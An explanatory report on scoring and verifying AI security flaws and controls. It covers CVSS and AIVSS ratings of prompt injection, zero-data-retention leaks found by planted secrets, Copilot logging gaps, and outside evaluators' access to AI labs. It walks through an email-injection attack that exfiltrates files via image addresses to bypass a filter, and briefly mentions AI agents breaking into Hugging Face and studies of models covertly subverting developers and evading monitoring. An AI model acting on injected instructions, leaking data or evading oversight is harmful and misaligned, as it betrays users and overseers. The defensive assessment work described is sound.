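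An agent's permissions also vary between customers, while the base score is the same for all of them. If an attack needs a particular setting, FIRST tells analysts to assume the setting is on. The email assistant's web access is off by default, but this doesn't lower its base score. Customers can adjust the score for their own situation by answering the optional environmental questions. A customer whose files are mostly public might rate its need for confidentiality low, which brings the score down to 5.2. A law firm that rates that need high gets 9.5, or Critical. A customer that keeps web access off, and so loses nothing, gets 0.

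Harmful content fits CVSS even less well. If a stranger's email makes the assistant leave out a fraud warning, an analyst could call that a loss of integrity, which FIRST defines in terms of the trustworthiness of information. But if a chatbot gives its own user instructions for making a poison, no confidentiality, integrity or availability is lost, and the score is 0. Version 4.0 has an optional question about human safety, but the answer doesn't change the score. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, by the bug bounty company Intigriti, accepts CVSS for many AI security findings but not for AI safety ones. The gap matters because most public AI incidents concern content safety, as Piao and colleagues found.

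The last problem is that customers can't patch a hosted service. Field Effect reports that Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft published its severity score on 11 June and NVD added its own on 10 July, according to the change log in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025). By then neither score could help customers decide what to repair first. They could still have used a notice of when the flaw existed, what it exposed and whether anyone had exploited it. Field Effect mentions no evidence of real attacks.

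Automated tools can miss that a flaw has already been fixed. EPSS is a daily estimate of the chance that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists EchoLeak's score as about 0.1% in early July 2025. In November 2026, GCVE listed it as 7.2%, above 94% of other flaws. A company that sorted its repairs by EPSS that month would put EchoLeak near the top, although Microsoft had fixed it eighteen months earlier.

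### Alternatives to a CVSS score

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) rates AI flaws mainly by what the attacker gains. Microsoft says it wants to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework for discussing impact. A prompt injection that steals another user's data, or performs privileged actions on their behalf, is Critical if it needs no user interaction and Important if it needs some, such as a click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the problem as a content issue and assesses it separately. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope.

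These rules are easy to apply and give the same rating whether data leaks from one component or two. Their ratings can also differ from CVSS ratings. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists another Copilot flaw as High under CVSS, with a score of 7.5, and Critical on Microsoft's scale. Microsoft's rules don't make clear whether routine use, such as asking the email assistant for a summary, counts as "user interaction", and so whether the leak is Important or Critical. CVSS version 4.0 has a suitable middle value, "passive", for limited and involuntary interaction.

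Google's bounty for abuse risks, which covered AI products before they got their own programme, based rewards on impact and probability. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set out the rewards in a three-by-three table, with up to $13,337 where both are high and only a public credit where both are low. Impact covers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, as well as the number of users at risk. Probability covers what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. CVSS base scores don't account for the number of users or the victim's chance of noticing. Both matter for the email assistant, since nothing in an ordinary-looking summary would alert the worker.

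The newer programme sorts reports into eight categories. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. A category is easier to argue about than a probability, but it gives less information about how likely an attack is.

OWASP's scoring system for agents, AIVSS, starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score and adds to it. The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1, including its autonomy, tools and memory. In version 0.8, OWASP combines them as follows:

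Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is normally 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the email leak scores 7.0 under version 4.0. An assessor might give 1 point each for autonomy, taking instructions in ordinary language and unpredictable behaviour, 0.5 each for tools, use of context, opacity and memory, and 0 for the other three factors. The points sum to 5, so the uplift is 3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.46, which raises the score to 8.5.

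AIVSS requires the assessor to write down what the agent can do, which CVSS doesn't. However, most of the ten features describe the product rather than the flaw, so they raise the score of every flaw in it. A flaw that only let a stranger make the same assistant write in rhyme would score 0 under CVSS but 4.9, or Medium, under AIVSS. Unpredictability also raises the AIVSS score, whereas an analyst using CVSS might lower the score because the attack often fails. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and advises against comparing scores within the same severity band.

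Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An organisation answers a few questions, and the answers lead to a decision about what to do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes its answers to three of the questions in CVE records. For EchoLeak they are:

- Exploitation: none
- Automatable: yes
- Technical impact: total

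CISA changed its answer on impact from "partial" (11 June 2025, in OpenCVE's history) to "total" (14 June, in the GCVE entry). SSVC answers therefore need reasons as much as CVSS answers do. They are also coarse. CISA gave the same three answers (none, no, total) to Amazon's flaw, which scored 9.2, and to a prompt injection in GitLab, which scored 7.3. To decide which to repair first, a company would have to add what it knows about its own systems, as SSVC is designed to have it do. SSVC is probably the best of these schemes for ordering repairs, because it ends in a decision. OWASP's team is working on a version of SSVC for AI agents, to be used alongside AIVSS.

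### What the justification should contain

Whichever scheme the two sides use, they need the same facts. For the email assistant, the reviewer's justification could read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario rated | A worker asks for a summary of the day's mail, and a stranger's email makes the assistant send a company file to the stranger's server |
| Attacker's starting position | Can send email and run a web server; has no login |
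| Assumed customer settings | Web access on (the default is off); assistant can read shared files |
| Impact shown | The contents of one marked file arrived in 3 of 50 runs |
| Impact inferred | The attack could reach any file the assistant can read; not tested |
| Controls counted, with evidence | None; the vendor has mentioned an outgoing filter but supplied no test |
| Rating | 7.4, High (CVSS-B, version 3.1: AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:H/I:N/A:N) |
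| What would raise it | A leak that needs no request from the worker (8.6) |
| What would lower it | Evidence that the attack reaches only files of little value (4.7), or that a control reliably stops it |

FIRST already requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too. Comparing the two sides' vectors shows which answers they disagree on, but the reasons have to come from the rest of the table.

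Reviewers are most likely to claim more than their evidence supports when they infer impact. The high loss of confidentiality in this rating assumes that the assistant could leak any file it can read, but the test used only one marked file. The assumption is reasonable, because the hostile email told the assistant which file to find and could have named another. The reviewer could still test it with little effort by planting marked files in several folders. If only files in the worker's own folder leaked, the finding would be narrower and the rating might fall.

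Vendors are more likely to overreach on customer settings. If only 2% of customers turn web access on, the vendor can reasonably use that figure to decide which repair comes first. But it shouldn't use it to lower the severity rating, because those customers would read "low" and conclude that their files were safe. The vendor can instead publish the rating as "High if web access is on; not affected if it is off".

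Writing all this down takes longer than the five minutes an average CVSS assessment took in the survey by Wunder and colleagues. For a minor finding that both sides rate the same way, the vector and a sentence on the scenario are enough. The full table is for findings whose rating is disputed or would change what the vendor does.

### When the vendor cites an untested filter

Suppose the vendor lowers the rating from High to Low, saying that an outgoing filter blocks company data in web addresses, but gives no test results. The reviewer should ask when the filter was switched on. If it was running during the reviewer's 50 runs, it let three strings through, so the existing evidence already contradicts the vendor's argument. If the vendor added it afterwards, the original rating still describes the product customers were using until then.

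For the current product, the filter is a claimed control and shouldn't change the rating yet. The entry under "controls counted" should stay at "none", with the claim and its date beside it. The vendor can add a conditional rating, such as "Low if tests confirm that the filter blocks this attack".

OWASP's rules are unclear about how to score untested controls. By default, an assessor gives no credit for a control unless it has been shown to work. But the table of mitigation factors classes controls that haven't been validated under realistic attack as "partial", with a factor of 0.83. The email assistant, whose filter is untested, would score 8.5 under the default and 7.0 under the table. The default is the better rule, because the table lets a vendor lower the severity score by 1.5 points without showing that its filter works.

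This can be unfair to a vendor whose filter works, because the leak may stay near the top of the repair queue and delay work on a worse problem. But the vendor has the reviewer's failing case and can run it with the filter on, so it can correct the unfairness on its own, often within hours.

Even a test of the filter may not justify a "Low" rating. If the filter cuts the failure rate from 6% to 3%, a patient attacker needs 99 emails instead of 49 for a 95% chance of getting the file. The vendor should report the lower failure rate and leave the severity rating at High.

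## How does a missing control differ from one that is only claimed?

A control is missing when a reviewer has shown that the deployed product lacks it. A claimed control, such as the email assistant's outgoing filter, may well exist, but the reviewer's only evidence for it is the vendor's statement.

### Six states of a control

The evidence puts a control in one of six states. The wording in the table is for the email assistant's filter, with invented results.

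| State | Evidence | Wording in the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to be absent | The vendor's written admission, or the code or settings of the deployed version | "The product has no outgoing filter (vendor's email, 23 March)." | Build one, or withdraw the promise that depends on it |
| Claimed | The vendor's statement and nothing else | "The vendor states that a filter exists. The reviewer asked for evidence on 23 March and has received none." | The vendor supplies documents or permits a test |
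| Documented | A design note, policy or settings page that describes the control | "The vendor's design note describes a filter. The reviewer has not tested it." | Test the deployed product |
| Present but not active on every path | The control stops the data on one path, and the data leaves by another | "The filter blocks data in links. It does not check images." | Extend the control to the other paths, or close them |
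| Active but ineffective | The control runs, and the failure happens anyway | "The filter checked the address, and the string still arrived in 6 of 20 runs." | Redesign the control |
| Shown to work | Repeated tests of the deployed version, including attempts to get round the control | "The filter blocked all 60 attempts on the three paths listed, on the version and dates given." | None for now; test again when the product changes |

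A customer deciding whether to turn on web access should treat the first three states alike, because none of them is a reason to think files are safe. The vendor's engineers need to tell them apart because each state calls for different work. For example, they can extend a filter that ignores images, but that won't help if the filter already checks images and lets the data through.

An outside reviewer can seldom prove that a control is absent, because the marked string would also get through if a filter existed but failed. It is safer to write "No control stopped the data in these three runs", which stays true even if the vendor later produces evidence of a filter.

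### Two opposite mistakes

Reviewers sometimes write "absent" when the vendor hasn't shown them the control. If a reviewer reports that the email assistant has no outgoing filter, the vendor can respond with a screenshot of one. The leak is still real, but the argument is now about the reviewer's mistake, and readers will trust the other findings less. Engineers may also build a second filter when they only needed to extend the first.

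The opposite mistake, writing "in place" because the vendor said so, is usually more harmful. A customer who reads "in place" in an outsider's report will assume the outsider checked, and may turn on web access as a result. The vendor's staff may also be sincere but wrong, since the person who answers reports often doesn't configure the servers.

A vendor could exploit the reviewer's caution by withholding all evidence, so that no report ever calls its controls absent. Reviewers can counter this by recording what they asked for, when they asked, and what they received. An entry such as "Claimed; evidence requested on 23 March; none received by 20 April" is fair to the vendor and lets customers see that the requested evidence had not arrived by that date. The severity rating stays the same, as it does for any untested mitigation.

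### Design and operation

Financial auditors ask whether a control would prevent the harm if everyone and everything followed it (its design) and whether it actually ran that way over the period being audited (its operation). AS 2201, the US standard for audits of companies' internal controls, treats the two questions separately. It lists asking staff, watching the work, inspecting documents and performing the control again as ways to test operation, and says that asking staff is not enough on its own.

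The same distinction appears in SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines a software company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months. A reviewer who receives a SOC 2 report in place of evidence should check its type, its period and whether it covers the AI product. A Type 1 report from before the email assistant's launch would be no evidence about its filter.

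Whether a control operates needs particular attention in hosted AI products, which can change without notice. The security vendor Penligent describes an AI coding agent whose handling of users' data, including their code, changed materially although the program on their machines did not. One successful test therefore shows only that a control operated on the day of the test.

A control can also stop operating for reasons the vendor did not choose. In the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations users had chosen to delete and those held in "Temporary Chat" mode (Torek, 2025, *For Survivors Using Chatbots, ‘Delete’ Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted*). If a reviewer had confirmed deletion before the order, the evidence would have been sound, but the control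 would no longer have been operating. The review should record when the control operated and why it stopped, without implying that OpenAI had lied about the design.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST's Special Publication 800-53A, now in its fifth revision, is a manual for assessing the security and privacy controls in NIST's catalogue. Its three methods are to examine documents, settings and logs, to interview the people who build and run the system, and to test mechanisms and activities under set conditions and compare the actual results with the expected ones.

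The manual breaks each control into short statements that an assessor can find true or not. The catalogue's closest match for the email assistant's filter is AC-4, information flow enforcement. One statement under AC-4 is that the organisation has defined its policies on where information may flow, and another is that the system enforces them. An assessor can check the first by reading documents, but for the second the manual includes tests of the enforcement mechanisms.

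The assessor gives each statement one of two verdicts. "Satisfied" means that the evidence shows a fully acceptable result. "Other than satisfied" means either that the control has a fault or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that runs the system, so an AI vendor that withholds its evidence would not earn "satisfied".

That is a good rule for a verdict, but "other than satisfied" alone doesn't show whether the assessor found a broken filter or never saw one. NIST expects assessors to explain that verdict, and reviewers can use the six states to do so briefly.

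Splitting the control into statements also helps an outside reviewer with a trial account. The reviewer can examine public documentation and test the product, though usually only at the depth the manual calls "basic", meaning without knowledge of its internals. Interviews are possible only if the vendor agrees to them. An engineer might say that the filter runs only in the browsing tool, which would show the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer should record the answer as a claim until a document or a test supports it.

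### The Dragos experiment

In 2026 a team at the industrial security company Dragos tested zero data retention (ZDR), a privacy control that many AI customers rely on. Businesses often reach AI models through a router, a service that takes requests in one place and passes them to inference providers, the companies that run the models. Customers can ask for ZDR, which *Zero Data Retention*, a page in the router OpenRouter's documentation, defines as a provider not storing the customer's data for any period of time. Customers can't see a provider's disks, so for most of them ZDR is at best a documented control.

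*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three AI providers were breached, that prompts were stolen and that providers ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. Between July and November, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, led the work.

The team put unique secrets in every prompt, such as web addresses, links to private code repositories and login credentials, including working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. No legitimate system had a reason to use the credentials, so a login attempt with one meant that somebody had read the prompt.

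UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, explains that Moore put each secret in only one request, to one provider. When a key turned up, the team could look up the request it came from, along with the time, model, provider and privacy settings. If the same key had gone to ten providers, its use would have shown only that at least one of them had leaked it.

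Even so, a secret identifies the route that a request took and not the company on that route that let it out. A request may pass through a router, a reseller and a host, each of which can read all of it. The team narrowed the possibilities in three ways:

- It sent otherwise identical requests for the same model through different resellers. If the secrets came back only from requests that had gone through one of them, that reseller was the likely source.
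- It used error messages and image downloads to work out which systems lay along a route. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* gives a total of roughly 2,000 routes, hundreds of which included a system that the team could not identify.
- It noticed that one breached provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran. Moore concluded that the attackers were copying requests at the point where they entered the provider's systems.

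### Thieves, resellers and a link scanner

Attackers had been taking data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred bait AWS keys. Within hours they tried some of the keys, and they also searched for more credentials and tried to add their own users. AWS received tens of thousands of calls made with the bait keys. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

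Other leaks needed no break-in. One marketplace sends requests to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. A reseller who turns on ordinary request logging can read and keep the prompts, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The resellers the team traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to Dragos's test servers one attempt at a time. Dragos has not named the marketplace.

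The third result concerned a Chinese AI lab, which Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies as MiniMax. From July through October, the lab's systems opened web addresses from more than half of the requests the team sent to its models. Among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds. The same thing happened when the requests went through US hosting companies that resold the lab's models.

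A setting that prevented this behaviour would have brought the share for marked requests close to zero. The share was instead higher than for unmarked requests, though this doesn't show that the setting attracted attention, because the two groups may have differed in model or route.

### The providers' replies

OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of the 125 were on the researchers' list, and OpenRouter added others as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified customers who might be affected.

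Several companies have since explained what went wrong. The first three accounts below come from ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, and MiniMax published its own notice on 24 November.

| Company | Its explanation | Period affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
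| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | 28 May to 11 November |
| MiniMax | Its security monitoring copied web addresses out of some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some of them | Not given |

ENTER.CO and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* both report that the three providers OpenRouter removed were Together AI, Phala and Novita. OpenRouter itself had not named them by 1 December. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* notes that nothing in the report it covers links the three companies' disclosures to the removals. The names may well be right, and Phala's dates fit the largest breach, but on this evidence a reviewer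 could write only that the three companies disclosed incidents, not that OpenRouter removed them.

### Did providers break the promise of zero retention?

The experiment shows that secrets from prompts marked zero data retention (ZDR) reached people and systems that should not have had them. A customer who took the setting to mean "nobody else will read this" now has good reason to stop believing it. But ZDR is a promise about storage, so whether a provider broke it depends on how the data got out.

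An intruder on a live server can copy each request as it arrives, even if the provider deletes it a second later. Constantin quotes Moore as saying, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Such a theft shows that the provider failed to keep intruders out, but the retention control may still have worked as documented. The Together AI incident was different because the outsider downloaded stored prompts, and real zero retention would have left nothing to download. It is unclear from ENTER.CO's account whether any of those samples came from customers who had asked for zero retention.

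MiniMax's notice is the clearest evidence against the promise itself. The company accepts that some of the affected requests were marked ZDR and that it stored addresses from the requests in its security logs. It says that it recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, has deleted the web addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* says that MiniMax has turned the mechanism off on the forwarding paths "it has confirmed", so there may be others.

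A logged address is part of the prompt, and a private link can be its most sensitive part. MiniMax could argue that logging an address is not storing a prompt, but that argument fails under OpenRouter's definition of no storage for any period. It is slightly stronger under another OpenRouter wording, "no routine storage of prompts or responses after processing", which has an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* has a similar exception for flagged images. Because one label covers several promises, a reviewer testing such a claim should quote the exact wording the customer saw, with its date and exceptions.

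It also matters which company made which promise. OpenRouter's setting restricts requests to endpoints that have a zero data retention (ZDR) policy. The router can do this correctly even if a provider ignores its own policy or forwards the request to a company without one. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* describes a somewhat stricter gateway. It excludes operators that only report which provider they use, because the gateway can't verify their reports, and it relies on providers with verified agreements to delete data. Verifying an agreement is still a test of the control's design, so someone has to check separately that the provider deletes the data.

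### Where the marked secrets fall short as evidence

An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software opens links automatically. Dragos saw large US providers return to fetch addresses too. A system could open a link while processing the request and store nothing. A much later visit is harder to explain this way, since somebody must have kept the address. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* quotes Dragos on visits to addresses months after a single request, and on one link that ended up in an internal company chat in China. An automatic alert or a person might have posted it there.

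The absence of a signal proves even less, because a marked secret produces a signal only when somebody uses it, not when a provider stores it. Two million prompts over 2,000 routes is an average of 1,000 per route. If a provider stored every prompt but somebody tried only one stored secret in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 prompts would produce no signal is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. OpenRouter is adopting the researchers' method for continuing tests, and will require endpoints to pass validation before they regain ZDR status. Passing doesn't show that a provider keeps its promise, although the method can catch one that breaks it. Somebody with inside access has to check what the provider stores.

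The study also doesn't measure how common leaks are across the industry. Its evidence covers three breached hosts, some resellers and one lab's link scanner, which is too little to support Cybernews's conclusion that information in prompts "doesn't remain private at all". Dragos sells security products and has an interest in alarming results, but MiniMax has confirmed the mechanism behind many of the opened links, and OpenRouter dropped three suppliers in response to the findings.

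In the table, a fair entry for MiniMax would be "documented; not active for web addresses in some forwarded requests, according to the vendor". For the three breached hosts, the retention entry should stay at "documented", with a separate finding on the intrusion.

### Copilot's audit log and confidentiality labels

Two failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot show that a control can exist and be well documented but still not cover every path. Companies use Microsoft's audit log to see who has read which file, and the log should include files that Copilot reads for a user. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it. Copilot gave the summary, but the log did not record that it had read the file.

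An employee planning to leave with company secrets could have used this flaw to read files without the log recording it, and might have triggered it by accident. Microsoft fixed the problem in August 2025 but issued no CVE number and did not plan to notify customers. The fix could not restore the missing log entries, and companies that had relied on the log in an investigation or court case had no way to know that it might be incomplete. When a logging control fails, the remedy should therefore include a notice giving the dates of the gap.

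The second failure involved a policy that customers can set to keep Copilot from processing emails they have labelled confidential. In January 2026 Microsoft found that Copilot's chat was summarising labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, and attributed this to an error in its code. A reviewer who tested the policy only on the inbox could have run hundreds of tests without seeing a failure and wrongly concluded that the policy worked.

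The log and the labels each worked on some paths and failed on others, so neither "absent" nor "in place" would have been accurate. A useful description names the path where the control fails, for example "does not apply to Sent Items and Drafts".

Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, is an example of the next state in the table, a control that is active but ineffective. Live Science's *Popular AI chatbots have an alarming encryption flaw* explains that the chatbots' traffic was encrypted, but the researchers could still infer the subject of a conversation from the size and timing of the packets. The remedy is to change what an eavesdropper can observe, for instance by adding random padding to the messages. Turning on encryption in more places would not have helped. Some vendors deployed fixes, some declined, and some never answered the researchers.

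The encryption still served its main purpose of keeping the text of the messages secret, so a review that calls it "ineffective" should also state the threat model. A reviewer could write that the encryption "prevents an eavesdropper from reading messages but not from inferring their subject".

### The email assistant's filter covers links but not images

In the invented case, the reviewer has recorded the outgoing filter as claimed. The vendor now says it turned the filter on after the reviewer's 50 runs, on 20 March, and sends a two-page design note. The filter compares each address that the browsing tool is about to open with the text of the files the assistant has read, and blocks the address if it finds a match.

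The control is now documented, and reviewers can use the note to decide where to test it. The control covers only the browsing tool, but the assistant can also put images in its summaries. The worker's app displays an image by requesting it from a web address. If that address ends with the contents of a company file, the request sends those contents to whoever runs the server, just as opening a link does.

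The reviewer first tests the filter directly, without the hostile email, using Moore's method on a very small scale. As the owner of the trial account, the reviewer openly asks the assistant to open an address that ends with a marked string, then to show an image from an address of the same kind. Each attempt uses a new string, and links and images go to different servers, so any request that arrives can be traced to a particular attempt and to either a link or an image.

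| Test on 24 March | Attempts | Requests that reached the server |
|---|---|---|
| Link ending with the marked string | 20 | 0 |
| Link with no company data, for comparison | 20 | 20 |
| Image address ending with the marked string | 20 | 20 |
| Hostile email that asks for such an image | 50 | 4 |

The comparison matters because a broken browsing tool could also have produced the first result. Twenty attempts without a failure are, alone, still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The vendor can strengthen the result by supplying a log of 20 blocked addresses. The image results leave little doubt that the filter never checks that path, and the last row shows that a stranger can exploit the gap.

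The report can now be specific:

> The filter blocks marked data in addresses that the browsing tool opens (0 of 20 arrived). It does not check the addresses of images in summaries (20 of 20 arrived). A stranger's email exploited this gap in 4 of 50 runs (8%, interval 3% to 19%). The tests were run on 24 March 2026 with the app build shown on the settings page. The server version was not shown.

An assessor using SP 800-53A would probably mark as satisfied the statement that the vendor has defined a policy on outgoing data, but not the statement that the system enforces it. The vendor was truthful about having a filter, so it would have been wrong to report the control as absent. Reporting it as in place, however, would have left customers open to the same theft by another path.

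The vendor could apply the same filter to image addresses, but the reviewer should first ask the assistant to write the string backwards in a link. If the reversed string gets through, the filter doesn't stop disguised data even in links, which it already covers, and would have the same weakness with images. Loading links and images only from a list of approved sites would be more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising the data. The reviewer should test the list too, because an approved site where anyone can open an account, such as a file-sharing service, could still pass the data to an attacker.

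## What access do reviewers need, and who checks the fix?

With only a trial account, the reviewer showed that the email assistant's filter blocked links but ignored images. To rule out other ways for data to leave, the reviewer would also have to read the code that makes outgoing requests or question an engineer who knows it.

Reviewers need little access to demonstrate a failure, but they need a great deal to show that a system doesn't fail, because a clean result is only as reliable as their knowledge of what there was to test.

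### What each kind of access can support

| Access | What the reviewer might conclude about the email assistant | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The hostile email that asks for an image leaked a file in 4 of 50 runs | Whether other paths leak too, and whether real customers lost files |
| Design documents and settings | The vendor meant the filter to cover links only | Whether the deployed product matches the documents |
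| Logs | No similar request left any customer's account in March | Whether the logs are complete |
| Source code | Every outgoing request passes through one function, or some bypass it | Whether the servers run this code |
| Interviews with staff | The team knew about images and postponed the work | Whether these people knew everything, and felt free to speak |

Each kind of access helps reviewers check the others. An engineer's remark can show which file to read, and the code can show which requests the logs omit.

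Reviewers can underrate a flaw if they stop too early. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped a team at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, understand the product's architecture, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, and the whole chain worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer for that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into.

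Reviewers also need enough time to use their access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now has six staff inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that those six people will spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. A report should therefore list what the reviewers examined, since this will be much less than what they were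 free to examine.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust from the company, and call the ranks AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on and can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company; speaks mainly about one system's properties | The peak of practice in January 2026; recommended starting point for frontier AI |
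| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

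The levels matter most when a review finds nothing wrong. A stranger with a trial account who receives the test string has shown that the leak is real, without any inside information. But if an auditor reports that the assistant never sends data out, a customer needs to know whether the auditor read the code or accepted the vendor's description of it. Even at AAL-2, the vendor could have hidden something important from the auditor.

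Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do such reviews and benefit from demand for them. This makes their judgement that the two highest levels are out of reach more credible, since that judgement limits what their own organisations can promise.

### The terms inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Most of the resulting work concerns models that misbehave without an attacker's help, but the same contract terms would determine what a security reviewer could find and publish.

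Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, the METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic reserves these terms for the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

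A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, and will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results).
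- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI had already tried a version of this with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe their time at the company from 21 July to 11 August. They could read internal code, internal documents and the monitoring system's settings, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found gaps in the monitoring.

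The table compares four of these arrangements. Apollo's terms come from a long quotation in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce's terms come from its own *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The summer pilot's publication terms come from The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

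| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about models subverting their developers | Selected tests and models; Transluce can request more, and OpenAI decides | The monitoring system as it stood on 21 July |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | OpenAI could redact sensitive information |
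| Can the reviewer disclose them? | Yes, and dispute them in public | It can explain how they affect its conclusions | It can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions | Not independently |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Its own report, with no results on internal-only models | A broad summary |

The summer pilot shows that deep access doesn't guarantee an informative public report. OpenAI received 61 pages, while everyone else got the summary. A reader can't tell whether a subject is missing from that summary because the reviewers found nothing or because OpenAI asked them to leave it out. METR and Redwood expect later reviews to be more transparent, and the autumn terms are an improvement.

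### Who sets the scope, and who may speak

OpenAI keeps much more control over scope than Anthropic does. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed, though METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

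Transluce will publish what further access it requested, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good partial remedy that any reviewer can adopt. In the email assistant's case, the entry might read "We requested the filter's source code on 2 April and were refused on 6 April, so we can't say whether other paths bypass it."

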